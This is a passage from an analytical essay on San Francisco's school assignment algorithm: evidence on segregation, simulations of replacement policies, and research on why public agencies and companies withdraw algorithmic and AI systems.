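The largest rise came in the 1990s, well before the present algorithm. A court-approved agreement then limited the share of any racial group in a school, but families could ask to transfer. Almost 40% of pupils attended school on a transfer in 1991, and 56% did by 1999. That year a court settlement barred the district from using race at all, and the schools resegregated further. "We told the court it was going to happen," the board member Jill Wynns told Education Week (2000).

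From 2002 the district used an earlier computer formula, the Diversity Index, designed to mix pupils by family income, mother's education and similar factors. Families could list up to seven schools, and the number of racially isolated schools kept growing. In 2011 the district replaced this choice system with another, so comparing the years before and after can't show what effect choice had. SFUSD's statement that its schools are more segregated than thirty years ago can't isolate that effect either, because the district still had racial caps then.

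The counts after 2011 are also weak evidence. An increase of seven schools in five years is small enough that changes in the city's population could explain it, and the staff slides suggest that it did not last. The count also depends on the racial categories used. When San Francisco Public Press counted Asian and Filipino pupils as one group, as the Census does, it found 39 isolated schools in 2013–14 instead of 28.

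The staff analysis of 2016 is better evidence, because it compared citywide choice with neighbourhood assignment in the same city, not with an earlier year. It suggests that segregation was worse under choice than it would have been under neighbourhood assignment, but it doesn't show that the procedure that processed the choices was at fault. According to KQED's *Is desegregation dead*, which describes a San Francisco Chronicle investigation, parents mostly chose schools where the other children looked like their own.

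Evidence from other cities also suggests that the algorithm matters little to segregation. Lagos, Saltmarsh and Liu (2025), in *The Effect of Centralized-Admission School Lotteries on Between-School Segregation*, followed the 300 largest US school districts from 2000 to 2022. They identified 71 that had adopted a centralised lottery, and used the different adoption dates to estimate its effect. They found no effect on the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to change schools for both groups to be spread evenly. The White share of enrolment in Black pupils' schools rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the White share across the districts had risen by 2.0 points. An average over many districts can't rule out an effect in one city, though it makes a large one less likely.

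The most defensible conclusion is that the system failed to stop segregation. The Stanford team that worked with the district said something similar in November 2026, writing in an abstract that Roth reproduces that citywide choice policies "have largely failed to reverse these trends".

The district still bears some responsibility, because it also wrote the priorities. In *School Choice and Segregation*, Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026) simulated a different rule for neighbouring Oakland that gave low-income children priority at schools with mostly better-off pupils. In the simulation, segregation fell substantially and few additional families left the district. San Francisco's CTIP1 priority applied at every school, including those where most pupils already held it, so it did nothing to steer those pupils towards more mixed schools.

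Any assignment rule would also have had a limited effect because it could apply only to children in public schools. In 2015, 33% of the city's children were White, but only 12% of its public school pupils were.

### Whose frustration the board heard

Robertson and colleagues recruited their interviewees through four parenting groups on email and Facebook, and held the interviews in English. Twelve of the 13 filled in a survey about themselves. All twelve lived in households where a parent had a bachelor's degree, and nine of those households had a parent with a graduate degree. One interviewee reported a low income, one was partly Hispanic, and none was Black. The researchers call this a serious gap because integration was the district's main goal.

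They also report hearing nothing new after about ten interviews. Because the sample was not very varied, this shows only that well-educated parents had similar complaints.

Families complain when they get less than they expected and know how to object, but an assignment can leave a child worse off than she should be even if her parents expected nothing better. Parents without CTIP1 missed their first choice 42% of the time, so they had far more reason to complain than CTIP1 parents, who missed it 4% of the time. Yet CTIP1 children went to the lower-scoring schools. Rachel Norton, the board member who later co-wrote the 2018 resolution, had noticed this by 2015. She told San Francisco Public Press that the rules favoured advantaged families, but "many of the most advantaged parents think they're disadvantaged by that system".

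San Francisco Public Press also interviewed an undocumented mother from Mexico, whom it called Adalina Hernandez. She had no computer or email address, and the forms confused her. The district told her that Bryant Elementary was her neighbourhood school, and she sent her son there. Almost 90% of its pupils were Latino and its results were among the worst in the district. She was not unhappy with the school. She liked being able to talk to the other parents, and she did not know what the test scores meant.

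It is hard to say whether the system harmed her son. By the board's goals it did, because he attended the kind of isolated school that the policy aimed to eliminate. But she said the school offered something that a higher-scoring one across town might not. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council had raised a related concern, that Black pupils also faced racism in diverse classrooms. An operator can't assume that every quiet family is a victim who lacks information, but it also can't treat her silence as approval, since she never had a realistic chance to compare schools.

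Some disadvantaged parents did everything the process demanded and were bitterly disappointed. Melvin Canas and Delfina Ramirez, who are Hispanic and worked as cooks, took unpaid time off to tour more than a dozen schools, according to *San Francisco had an ambitious plan to tackle school segregation*, a New York Times story reprinted by Pulse Uganda. They ranked 15 schools and got their second-to-last choice, where fewer than a third of pupils met state standards in reading and maths. Parents who complain about the system can therefore also be parents it has harmed. A recruitment notice in an English-language parents' group would probably not have reached this couple.

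The usual ways of objecting also take time or money. Parents on Reddit advised going to the enrolment office repeatedly in person, or staying on waitlists until ten days into the school year. Other families left, and Allman and colleagues put the share of applicants who ended up in private or charter schools at nearly 20%. A district that tracks complaints and departures will learn most about the families with the most options, and the 2026 online survey had much the same bias.

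A ballot reaches more people. In 2011, San Francisco voters narrowly rejected Proposition H, which called for neighbourhood schools (Rice, Henderson and Hunter, 2017, *A Spatial Analysis of Voting on San Francisco’s Student Assignment System*). The result was a useful check on the impression that everyone wanted a school near home, but most voters had no child in the system, and Hernandez could not vote.

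### Backlash as a trigger, and what the district could have measured sooner

Parents said the process was opaque and suspected that tactics mattered, and they were right about both. Backlash like this is a reasonable trigger for a review.

Parents' complaints are a poor guide to the remedy. When parents could not get their children into a popular local school, the obvious response was to give local children higher priority, and the board was considering this in 2015. The district projected that the change would increase racial polarisation. Complaints would probably have fallen, and an operator that relied on them alone would have recorded a success, while the problem the system was supposed to solve got worse.

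The district had better evidence, some of it from before the 2011 system started. Under the previous system, the Diversity Index, it had found that the applicants to each school were racially isolated, so the formula could do little to mix students. It also knew that African American and Latino families tended to apply after the popular schools had filled, and a court-appointed monitor had urged more outreach. The 2011 design assumed that families of different races would want the same schools and would apply on time, but both assumptions had already failed under the Diversity Index.

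After 2011, the district could have checked the lists every January, before it assigned any children. If almost all the applicants to a school belong to one group, no order of priorities will integrate it. Orla O'Keeffe, the district's policy director, made essentially this point in 2015. Late applications were just as easy to count and much easier to fix. Masharika Maddison, who ran the parents' organisation that held enrolment workshops, estimated that fewer than 200 African American families were missing the deadline and thought better communication could solve the problem.

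The comparison of schools by CTIP1 status needed only the district's enrolment records and public test results, so the district could have made it for the first intake, in autumn 2011. Robertson and colleagues published their comparison ten years later.

Counts of isolated schools could have missed some segregation, because a school can look integrated while its classrooms are not. San Francisco Public Press found that Starr King Elementary was the most racially balanced school in the district because its Mandarin immersion programme attracted Chinese and White families. A mother with two children in that programme said that it and the general programme were "racially pretty separate". Since the computer assigns children to programmes, the district could also have measured segregation between programmes.

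Nothing in the policy would have required the board to act on these numbers. The board had the count of 28 schools by early 2015 and the comparison with neighbourhood assignment in 2016, but it did not vote until December 2018. The policy set a goal on racial isolation without a figure or date for judging whether it had failed. To use such a count as a trigger, the board would have had to choose the threshold and the racial categories before seeing the results. Otherwise its members could have argued indefinitely over whether the city had 28 isolated schools or 39.

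## Simulations: comparing replacements before any is launched

A school district can use applications that families have already submitted to simulate several assignment systems on a computer, though it can't try them all on the same children and keep the best one. Researchers have run such simulations for San Francisco's board at least twice.

### Kasman's simulation and Norton's objection

In 2014, the board members Rachel Norton and Sandra Fewer proposed swapping two of the priorities, so that children from a school's attendance area would come ahead of children with CTIP1 addresses. They lost by one vote. Norton thought a CTIP1 address had become a "golden ticket" to the most popular schools, according to *San Francisco may re-emphasize neighborhood schools in their school choice plan* (2014), a post on Roth's blog that quotes the San Francisco Chronicle.

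Matt Kasman, a doctoral student at Stanford University, simulated the swap. He concluded that it would increase racial isolation only slightly, because it would affect just a few dozen children, San Francisco Public Press reported. The small number is plausible, since the order of the two priorities matters only at schools where both groups compete for the last few seats.

Norton gave the result little weight. She argued that Kasman had relied on the choices available under the existing system, and that parents might behave differently under a new one.

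Fewer's objection was sound, but it didn't help her case. More than half of applicants at the time left their attendance-area school off their lists, and some of them presumably saw little chance of getting in. With a better chance, more families might have listed it. The swap would then have affected more children than Kasman predicted and, because the city's neighbourhoods were segregated, would probably have increased racial isolation by more. Fewer also hoped that families would start to look first at nearby schools and help to build them up, but old lists can't show whether they would have.

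### Predicting lists under new rules

The next team tried to predict new lists instead of reusing old ones. Irene Lo, who studies assignment systems at Stanford, went to several board meetings with a colleague and then approached board members, according to Stanford's *Can Redesigning Lottery-Based School Choice Promote Diversity of Enrollment Across a City?* They began working with the district in 2019. Lo, Mentzer, Ashlagi and colleagues published their study, *Designing school choice for diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, in PNAS on 2 November 2026, and Roth reproduces its abstract. The preliminary 2022 draft, by Allman and colleagues, describes the method and earlier results.

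The researchers took the lists that families had submitted from 2014 to 2018 and estimated what made a programme attractive. Their model gives each programme a score, u, for each child. The score depends on the distance from home, the type of programme, whether the child has a sibling there, whether it is in the child's attendance area, whether an immersion programme uses the child's home language, and how popular the school is in general. The probability that the family ranks programme A first is then

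P(A) = exp(u(A)) ÷ [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C)) + …]

with one term below the line for every programme open to the child. To find the second choice, the model removes the first and repeats the calculation with the rest. If the rules change so that a family can apply to only ten schools, the researchers drop the others and calculate a new list.

In the estimates, distance strongly affects how families rank programmes. If the model measures distance in miles, a programme one mile away is about 16 times as likely to be ranked first as an otherwise identical one four miles away. For CTIP1 families, the ratio is about 20. Being in the child's attendance area makes a programme about 2.5 times as likely to be ranked first.

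Some of the lists from 2014 to 2018 may have been tactical, so the team repeated the estimates with lists from 2019 and 2020, after the district had switched to deferred acceptance. The results were similar.

The researchers ran deferred acceptance 100 times for each policy, using predicted lists for 4,772 applicants from the 2018–19 intake. They drew new lottery numbers for each run and averaged the results, because a single run could make a policy look good or bad by luck.

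The simulation's weakest step was to cut every predicted list to seven programmes, a length chosen because it best reproduced the real assignment of 2018–19. Many disadvantaged families submit shorter lists, so this step partly repeats the old system's mistake of assuming that everyone would take part equally.

The model in the draft also leaves out who attends a school. If San Francisco parents kept choosing schools where the other children look like their own, real schools would probably be less mixed than the simulated ones.

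### Zones, reserves and citywide priorities

The district had suggested three concepts: a neighbourhood school for every child with an optional choice process afterwards, small zones of 3 to 5 schools, and medium zones of 8 to 12. The researchers dropped the neighbourhood plan early because their first simulations showed no improvement in diversity over the existing system.

The researchers used an optimisation program to draw zones by joining the city's 58 attendance areas, within limits on seats, distance and the mix of pupils. The board wanted each zone to be in one piece and look compact, even if this made the schools less diverse. Zones with four to six neighbourhood schools were generally too small to overcome residential segregation, while in zones with nine to eleven, families had more room to sort themselves into different schools. The researchers chose a map of nine zones, most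 with six to eight neighbourhood schools.

They tested the map with and without *reserves*, which are seats at each school that children from a particular group can claim first. Suppose half of a zone's children live on blocks in diversity category 1, 30% in category 2 and 20% in category 3. A school with 60 kindergarten seats would reserve 30 for category 1, 18 for category 2 and 12 for category 3. The algorithm still works down families' lists, but each child has first claim on her own category's seats. In the standard version, other children can take reserved seats that a category doesn't fill, so a reserve doesn't leave seats empty as a strict quota might.

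The fourth column below shows a policy that kept citywide choice but replaced the old priorities. It divided children into three equal groups by the characteristics of their home blocks, and the more disadvantaged groups had priority at every school. A "higher-poverty school" is one where the share of children eligible for free or reduced-price lunch is more than 15% above the district's share.

| | Actual 2018–19 | Nine zones | Nine zones with reserves | Citywide choice with new priorities |
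|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American, Latino and Pacific Islander children assigned to higher-poverty schools | 29% | 24% | 11% | 11% |
| Average distance to school, miles | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| Children assigned within half a mile of home | 34% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| General programmes where a child's admission depends on the lottery | – | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| Children who got one of their top three choices | 80% | 64% | 59% | 74% |
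| Children sent three miles or more to a school they ranked fifth or lower | 4% | 5% | 6% | 10% |

The first column records what happened and the others are predictions, so small differences from the first column mean little, but large ones are still informative. In the simulations, zones alone reduced the concentration of disadvantaged children by only five percentage points, because families within a mixed zone still chose different schools. Adding reserves reduced it by another thirteen points.

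### Why no policy wins

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Lo and colleagues conclude that none of the policies they compared dominates another. In the table, zones with reserves reduce segregation and slightly shorten the average journey, but far fewer families get a school they wanted. Citywide choice with new priorities reduces segregation about as much and preserves more choice, but children travel half a mile further on average.

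The PNAS study includes another policy, which combines citywide choice with reserves and a priority based on distance. It reduced segregation more than the zones did but made assignments less predictable. The researchers acknowledged that the search in the 2022 draft reflected the district's preference for zones. That draft did not include this policy, so its simulations could not rank it against the zones.

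When no option is best on every goal, the decision depends on which goals count. The board ranked diversity first among its three goals, which did not include choice. This made zones with reserves look much better than they would have to a parent. *Optimization Meets Participation* (Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo) reports that district staff later scored candidate maps on ten measures: five for diversity, three for proximity, two for predictability and none for choice.

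Adding reserves to the zones also affected groups differently, which mattered for the board's first goal but did not show in the averages. The reserves cut the share of Latino children in higher-poverty schools from 26% to 9% but raised the share of African American children from 16% to 20%, compared with 9% under the citywide priorities. The intake included only about 240 African American children, so the increase was about ten children and the gap between the two policies was about 26. Allman and colleagues concluded that the citywide policy might be preferable if the aim was to keep minority children out of high-poverty schools. The board's 2020 policy used the zone design instead.

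### How well such forecasts hold up

Boston provides the best test of Norton's objection. In 2013 the city planned to change which schools each family could apply to, and it asked two economists to forecast the effects. They published their predictions before the first families applied under the new rules. Pathak and Shi (2018), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, then compared the predictions with what families did. Under the new rules, a typical applicant for the earlier of the two entry grades lost sixteen options, gained three and kept nine.

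Pathak and Shi used the same family of models as the San Francisco team. In one of the two grades, their forecasts were no better than a simple rule, which assumed that families prefer schools with better test results and, among similar schools, the nearest. Most of the error came from wrong guesses about who would apply. When Pathak and Shi put in the real applicants, the models beat the simple rule in both grades. Estimating the models again with the new lists barely improved them, because families' tastes had stayed much the same when their options changed.

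This answers a good part of Norton's objection. A model of this kind can predict reasonably well how families will rank a new set of schools, at least in the first year. It can't show whether they will come to like their local school after attending it for a few years, as Fewer had hoped and as the district hoped would happen in its zones. Allman and colleagues held families' preferences fixed, so their results leave out any such change.

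The Boston result also suggests that forecasts for San Francisco are most likely to fail in predicting how many families will apply and how many will stay. Many applicants leave for private or charter schools, and since the pandemic the number of kindergarten applicants has fallen and varied more from year to year. The draft doesn't account for families who would leave because of a new policy. In Oakland, Rothstein and colleagues found that children were more likely to stay in the district if it offered them their first choice. A plan that cuts the share of families who get one of their top three choices from 80% to 59% could lose some of the families it needs for mixed schools, although the simulated reform in Oakland had little effect on departures.

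A district can also learn from places that have already made the change. Seattle moved from district-wide choice to neighbourhood assignment, which Han describes as a unique opportunity to compare the two systems. Families there made real choices about where to apply and whether to leave, but those choices depended on Seattle's schools and geography, so families in another district might choose differently.

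### What the simulations left open

The simulations were one of the influences on the 2020 policy. In September 2020, SFUSD staff showed the board's committee slides that put the simulation results beside scores from community consultation. Small zones scored 3.5 out of 5, the neighbourhood plan 3.3 and medium zones 2.5. But staff reported that no set of contiguous small zones had yet matched the existing system on diversity. The board chose medium zones, the least popular of the three concepts, but never launched them.

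The predicted benefit had shrunk by the time the district was choosing a map. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues simulated zones with reserves again, using data up to 2023–24.

| Policy | African American, Latino and Pacific Islander children in higher-poverty schools | Children who got one of their top three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system, simulated | 18.6% | 88.0% |
| 6 zones with reserves | 14.9% | 81.3% |
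| 7 zones with reserves | 17.1% | 81.1% |
| 10 zones with reserves | 21.0% | 80.2% |
| 18 zones with reserves | 23.8% | 75.5% |
| Existing system with new attendance areas | 17.9% | 88.0% |

The best map now reduced the concentration by less than four percentage points, compared with eighteen in the 2022 draft, and ten zones made it worse. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one uses a simulated baseline, different maps and a different intake. It is therefore hard to say how much of the earlier benefit was ever real, but the case for zones was much weaker than it had seemed in 2020. In 2026 staff told the board that assignment rules alone do little for diversity, which fits the later figures better than the earlier ones.

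The zone designers also weighed seat shortages against other aims. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues give the example of a limit that allows a zone to have up to 20% too few seats. Some children in such a zone would go to citywide programmes or leave the district. But the 2020 policy guaranteed every child a place in her zone, so each zone needed enough seats for all its children even if none of them went elsewhere.

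By April 2023 the district also had separate research partnerships to study how parents choose schools, how to involve families in the design, and how to schedule buses, according to SFUSD's *Student Assignment Policy Research Partnerships*.

Option C, which the board chose in October 2026, resembles the earlier neighbourhood concept but gives families less choice. The researchers had dropped that concept six years before because it did nothing for diversity. Neither the 2022 draft nor the companion paper on zone maps simulates Option C. The closest test, in the last row of the table, keeps citywide choice and only redraws the attendance areas. The board's priorities had moved towards simplicity and a guaranteed place near home, so it didn't necessarily ignore the evidence. But it chose Option C without a published forecast of how the plan would affect the mix of pupils in each school. The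 district could still produce one before the final vote in April 2027, once it has draft boundaries.

### Replaying cases and running in parallel

An operator that wants to replace an AI system can do similar tests. It can *replay* logged cases, feeding past inputs to the candidate system and comparing its outputs with the old system's. It can also *run the candidate in parallel*, giving it live cases while the old system still makes the decisions. Both methods can reveal crashes, strange outputs and large differences between groups before the candidate affects anyone.

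Replay shares the flaw that Norton saw in Kasman's simulation. In a conversation with a chatbot, the user's second message depends on the first answer. Once the candidate gives a different answer, the user's later messages in the log are replies to something the candidate didn't say. Parallel running has the same limit, because users are still reacting to the old system. San Francisco could have run a zone algorithm on each January's real applications, which would have tested the software and the supply of seats. But families would have filled out those applications with the whole city to choose from.

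The comparison with school assignment is imperfect in other ways. Pathak and Shi could reproduce Boston's assignment procedure exactly, so their uncertainty was about the families. With a large AI model, the operator is also unsure how the system itself will behave on inputs that aren't in the logs. Results are harder to score, too. A researcher can calculate how far a child would travel under any assignment, but if a lender's old system refused a loan, the lender can't tell from the log whether the applicant would have repaid it.

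An AI company can give a new model to 1% of its users and withdraw it the same afternoon. The district can't easily try new rules on 1% of its kindergartners, because all the children compete for the same seats and a child may stay at her school for six years. A small live trial shows how people actually respond, so it answers Norton's objection better than a simulation does. But it also exposes those people to a system that nobody has yet shown to be safe. That risk is minor if the system recommends films and serious if it decides who receives a benefit.

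## Studies of many cancelled systems: what triggers a withdrawal

Before an operator uses simulations and trials to choose a replacement, something must make it want one. In San Francisco the *trigger*, the event or measurement that led the board to act, was both parents' complaints and counts of segregated schools. Three research teams have looked for triggers across many systems, and their answers differ partly because they searched in different places.

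### How the teams found their cases

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, searched news and government documents, and had found 61 by September 2020. They wrote detailed studies of 12 cases and interviewed 23 people.

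By design, the list leaves out every system that was criticized but kept. It also combines different kinds of cancellation. Agencies were already using 31 of the systems, so these are clear withdrawals. Another 9 ended after a pilot and 3 during development. The remaining 18 were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that apparently came before any use. San Francisco is on the list for banning its public agencies from using facial recognition, not for its school assignment system.

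In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns against algorithms, including unsuccessful ones. They used earlier research, experts and three databases of algorithmic harm to find systems that an operator had abandoned or that critics wanted abandoned. They picked 40 that covered many fields and had left enough documents for a detailed timeline. Operators had abandoned 24 of these, and the other 16 were still in use. The team counted a product as abandoned if at least one operator had dropped it, even if dozens of others still used it.

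Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, drew cases from AIAAIC, a crowdsourced repository of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the column on operators' responses for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" and read the 143 matching entries. They discarded 52, for example because the operator had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandonments, 77 of them (85%) after deployment. Since projects that end inside a company rarely reach a public database, Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 AI projects that their organisations had given up.

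The collections overlap. The *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, which lists Johnson and colleagues' cases, includes a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a New Zealand model for predicting child abuse. Both are also among the 61 government systems. Johnson and colleagues searched AIAAIC too. The studies' findings may agree partly because they cover some of the same cases.

### The reasons on record

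Redden and colleagues recorded every reason they could find for each cancellation, so one system can appear in several rows.

| Reason for cancelling | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
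| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The company stopped offering the system | 3 |

Agencies most often cancelled a system because they doubted it worked. Bristol's council, for example, stopped using software that rated the risk of benefit claims because the software had not saved staff as much work as expected. Kent Police dropped PredPol, a crime-prediction product, after five years. The force found it hard to show that the predictions had reduced crime, and it wanted to stop paying the licence fee.

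Outside pressure mattered more once a system was in use. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 withdrawals, compared with 7 of the other 30 cancellations. Reviews or legal challenges contributed to 18 of the 31. The legal total is inflated, because 9 of its 19 cases are city council bans.

The whole numbers in the table make it look more certain than it is. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that a court order leaves a clear record, whereas the influence of a newspaper story is much harder to establish. When the Los Angeles police gave up PredPol in April 2020, the police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, while a campaigner thought years of organising had led to the decision. Each had an obvious reason to prefer his own explanation, and both may have been partly right.

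Chappidi and Singh sorted their cases into six categories, again allowing more than one category per case. For the public cases, the table below uses the counts in the text of their paper. Their Table 3 differs slightly, mostly on organisational problems, where it lists 10 cases instead of 3. The survey column in Table 3 also includes 5 projects that went ahead although the respondents thought they should have stopped. The last column below counts only the 12 abandoned projects, using the paper's case-by-case table.

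| Reason for abandoning | 91 public cases | 12 practitioners' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (25%) |
| Feedback or resistance from people affected or involved | 48 (53%) | 6 (50%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 (42%) | 1 (8%) |
| Technical problems in development or performance | 26 (29%) | 11 (92%) |
| Lack of money, time, computing power or expertise | 4 (4%) | 6 (50%) |
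| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 (3%) | 8 (67%) |

In the public cases, people objected to discrimination or surveillance, and the press, campaigners and regulators took up the complaint. The practitioners described teams that could not get good data, had never defined success, lost their managers' support, or found it easier to buy a product than to build one. Feedback appears in about half the cases in each group. In the public cases it was frequently a backlash on social media or criticism from experts, while in the practitioners' cases it often came from people the team had consulted.

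The public cases and the practitioners' projects also differ in timing. Most of the public cases had reached deployment, whereas only one of the practitioners placed the abandonment at that stage. A project the public has never encountered can't provoke a public backlash, however unethical it is, so the comparison doesn't show that ethics drives the withdrawals the public sees and money drives the rest. The practitioners also described only twelve projects, and they were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, Slack and mailing lists, so their accounts can't show what is typical.

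The government cases help to separate these explanations. They were also public, and half had been in use, but the most common reason for cancelling them was doubt about their effectiveness. So ethical concerns probably dominate in AIAAIC in good part because the repository was set up to collect harms and controversies. An operator choosing its own triggers for withdrawal should watch performance and cost as well as complaints.

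### From discovery to death

Reasons alone don't show how a complaint turns into a decision. Johnson and colleagues built a timeline for each of their 40 cases and found six recurring phases:

1. **Discovery:** the public learns that a system exists, or that it may cause harm.
2. **Diagnosis:** critics collect evidence by testing the system's outputs or by investigating the choices of the people who built it.
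3. **Dissemination:** critics take their case to the press, social media or the street.
4. **Dialogue:** the operator responds to its critics, whether by denying the harm or by acknowledging it.
5. **Decision:** the operator repairs the system, leaves it alone or ends it, or a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. **Death:** the operator moves away from the system, and people it harmed may seek redress.

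The phases can repeat, overlap or not occur at all, and their speed varies widely. In 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An association executive accused her of lying. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Jordan's government launched an algorithm for distributing cash aid in 2019 and was still using it when the study appeared in 2024. The government had repaired the system after complaints, and it now predicts who is eligible but no longer how much they should get.

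A timeline can still mislead about causes. Johnson and colleagues say a crime-prediction pilot in Pittsburgh ended in June 2020, after the protests over George Floyd's murder and a petition with 3,600 signatures. But Redden and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the mayor had paused the pilot in December 2019. If that is right, the petition can't have triggered the pause. Students had begun organising and requesting records after a paper revealed the pilot in October 2018, so earlier criticism may have contributed.

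Operators chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and few publicly explained why. Where a system had been in use, most operators did not revisit its past decisions. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, for instance, nobody looked again at the CVs that an abandoned hiring tool had rejected. Britain's exam boards were an exception, because they replaced the grades that an algorithm had assigned. Most operators also paid no compensation.

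The effects that remain after an algorithm is withdrawn are called its *algorithmic imprint*. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that regulation should also cover the period after withdrawal, with procedures for decommissioning a system and duties to repair the damage. San Francisco's imprint will be large even if the old system stops on time, because older children will presumably stay at the schools where it placed them.

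A product withdrawn in one city can also stay in use in others. PredPol's maker kept contracts with other US cities after Los Angeles stopped using the product, and changed its name to Geolitica. In 2023 another police-technology company acquired some of its intellectual property. Chappidi and Singh found similar cases among the entries they discarded. In one, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued to operate them in Pittsburgh.

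### What makes an ending faster

Johnson and colleagues compared systems that operators dropped within days with those that took months or years to drop, and identified seven factors behind the difference. The factor that best explains Tessa's quick withdrawal is whether people are *users* of a system or only its *subjects*. People who talk to a chatbot know it is there and can test it and post the result, whereas people whose benefits are calculated by an algorithm may not know it exists and can't simply go elsewhere.

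*Dependencies* make withdrawal harder. An operator can switch off a stand-alone chatbot with little effect on anything else, but a benefits agency that loses its algorithm still has to decide who gets what. When a court struck down the system that allocated home care in Arkansas, officials had to find another method quickly.

Public notice determines when criticism can start. Pittsburgh ran its pilot for more than a year before the public heard of it, while some operators that announced their plans early dropped them before the system could do harm. The visibility of criticism, especially in the media, affects how soon the operator responds. Oregon stopped using a child-protection tool two weeks after an Associated Press story. Another factor is the purpose the operator claims for the system, which critics can attack. The last two are how much access independent auditors have and how willing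 lawmakers and regulators are to step in.

All seven factors are plausible, but their strength is unknown. Johnson and colleagues don't report how the 24 abandoned systems and the 16 survivors compare on each one. Their selection also favoured publicised cases, because they needed good documentation and much of it is news coverage. A campaign that succeeded without any press would have had little chance of being included.

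### San Francisco against the phases and factors

San Francisco went through the phases in an unusual way. Nobody had to discover the assignment system, because the board had adopted it in public and parents applied through it every January. The district did part of the diagnosis when it compared citywide choice with neighbourhood schools in 2016. Robertson and colleagues' analysis of interviews and application data appeared more than two years after the board had voted. There was plenty of dialogue in hearings, workshops and surveys. The board has made its decision three times, in 2018, 2020 and 2026, and the system is still running.

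Most of the factors would have predicted a quick end. Parents use the system directly, the priorities are public, the local press covered the complaints, and a journalist obtained application records on request. An elected board runs the system, so critics could persuade or replace its members without needing a court or a regulator. Yet if the district keeps to its timetable, almost ten years will pass between the first vote and the first intake under new rules.

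Dependencies on the assignment system probably explain much of the delay. Thousands of children need a kindergarten place every year, and the way the district fills those places affects school budgets, staffing, language programmes and closures. These dependencies led to several of the postponements, but they can't explain all ten years, because the pandemic and the payroll failure were unrelated to them.

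San Francisco's parents also had to agree on another way to share out places at popular schools, a difficulty that none of the seven factors covers. Tessa's critics only had to agree that the chatbot should stop. Many parents who hated the lottery wanted to keep the choice that came with it. An elected operator has to listen to them as well as to the people who want the system gone, so it can find it easier to vote against an unpopular system than to vote for any particular replacement.

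### Why the collections give no odds

None of the three collections shows how likely a backlash is to end a system, which is what anyone campaigning against one would like to know. Redden and colleagues collected only cancelled systems, so their figure is 100%. In Johnson and colleagues' collection, 60% of cases ended in cancellation, but they chose cases for variety and documentation, and stopped adding them when they found nothing new in further cases. The AIAAIC figure, 4% of entries, looks most like a rate, but the entries are incidents rather than systems, not all of them involve a backlash, and a withdrawal counts only if someone recorded it as a response.

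The probability in question is

P(withdrawal after backlash) = systems withdrawn after a backlash ÷ all systems that met a backlash

The numerator of this fraction is roughly 26, the number of the 61 systems on Redden and colleagues' list that had faced criticism or protest from civil society. Nobody has counted the denominator, the total number of government systems that have met such criticism. The cancelled share would be half if that total were 52 and one in a hundred if it were 2,600, and the list would be the same in either case.

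Even the right probability would not show that the backlash caused the withdrawals. To show causation, researchers would have to compare it with the withdrawal rate among similar systems that met no backlash, and they can't list those systems either. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use.

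Incident databases can't fill the gap, because an incident has to pass several filters before it reaches one. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six: someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the report must be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The losses multiply, so a modest advantage at each filter makes a large difference overall. If incidents have a 50% chance of passing each filter, fewer than 2 in 100 will reach the database. If a vocal victim with a good lawyer raises that chance to 80% at every filter, about 26 in 100 such incidents will, making them about 17 times as likely to appear.

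The recorded incidents are also concentrated in the US, which accounted for 46.9% of the AIAAIC incidents in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), compared with 5.9% for China. A likely reason, given in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), is that the databases rely on media coverage and so over-represent large, English-speaking companies and other AI actors. The number of news reports on an incident is also an unreliable measure of public anger. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific volunteer often supplies many of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database, another of Johnson and colleagues' sources. One such volunteer described stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out.

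Slow harms are the hardest to find. Incident databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies a "sudden" one, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). A school system that becomes a little more segregated each year produces no such event, and neither does a parent who accepts a weak school without complaint.

These gaps probably make public pressure look more powerful than it is. The collections leave out failed campaigns that nobody reported and systems that agencies quietly dropped because the licence was too expensive. The cases still prove that a backlash can end a system within days or fail for years, but they don't show which outcome to expect.

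Public registers of government systems would supply part of the missing count, and they are the first of Redden and colleagues' ten recommendations. The others are to:

- give regulators and other public bodies the resources to hold agencies to account;
- strengthen agencies' ability to question suppliers before they buy;
- require impact assessments that address systemic injustice;
- review whether automated systems are legal;
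- make those who introduce a system prove that it is safe and effective;
- involve the public;
- find out where people do not want automation at all;
- account for the failures of similar systems elsewhere;
- adopt a "politics of care", which means taking time to consult the people affected and being willing to refuse a system.

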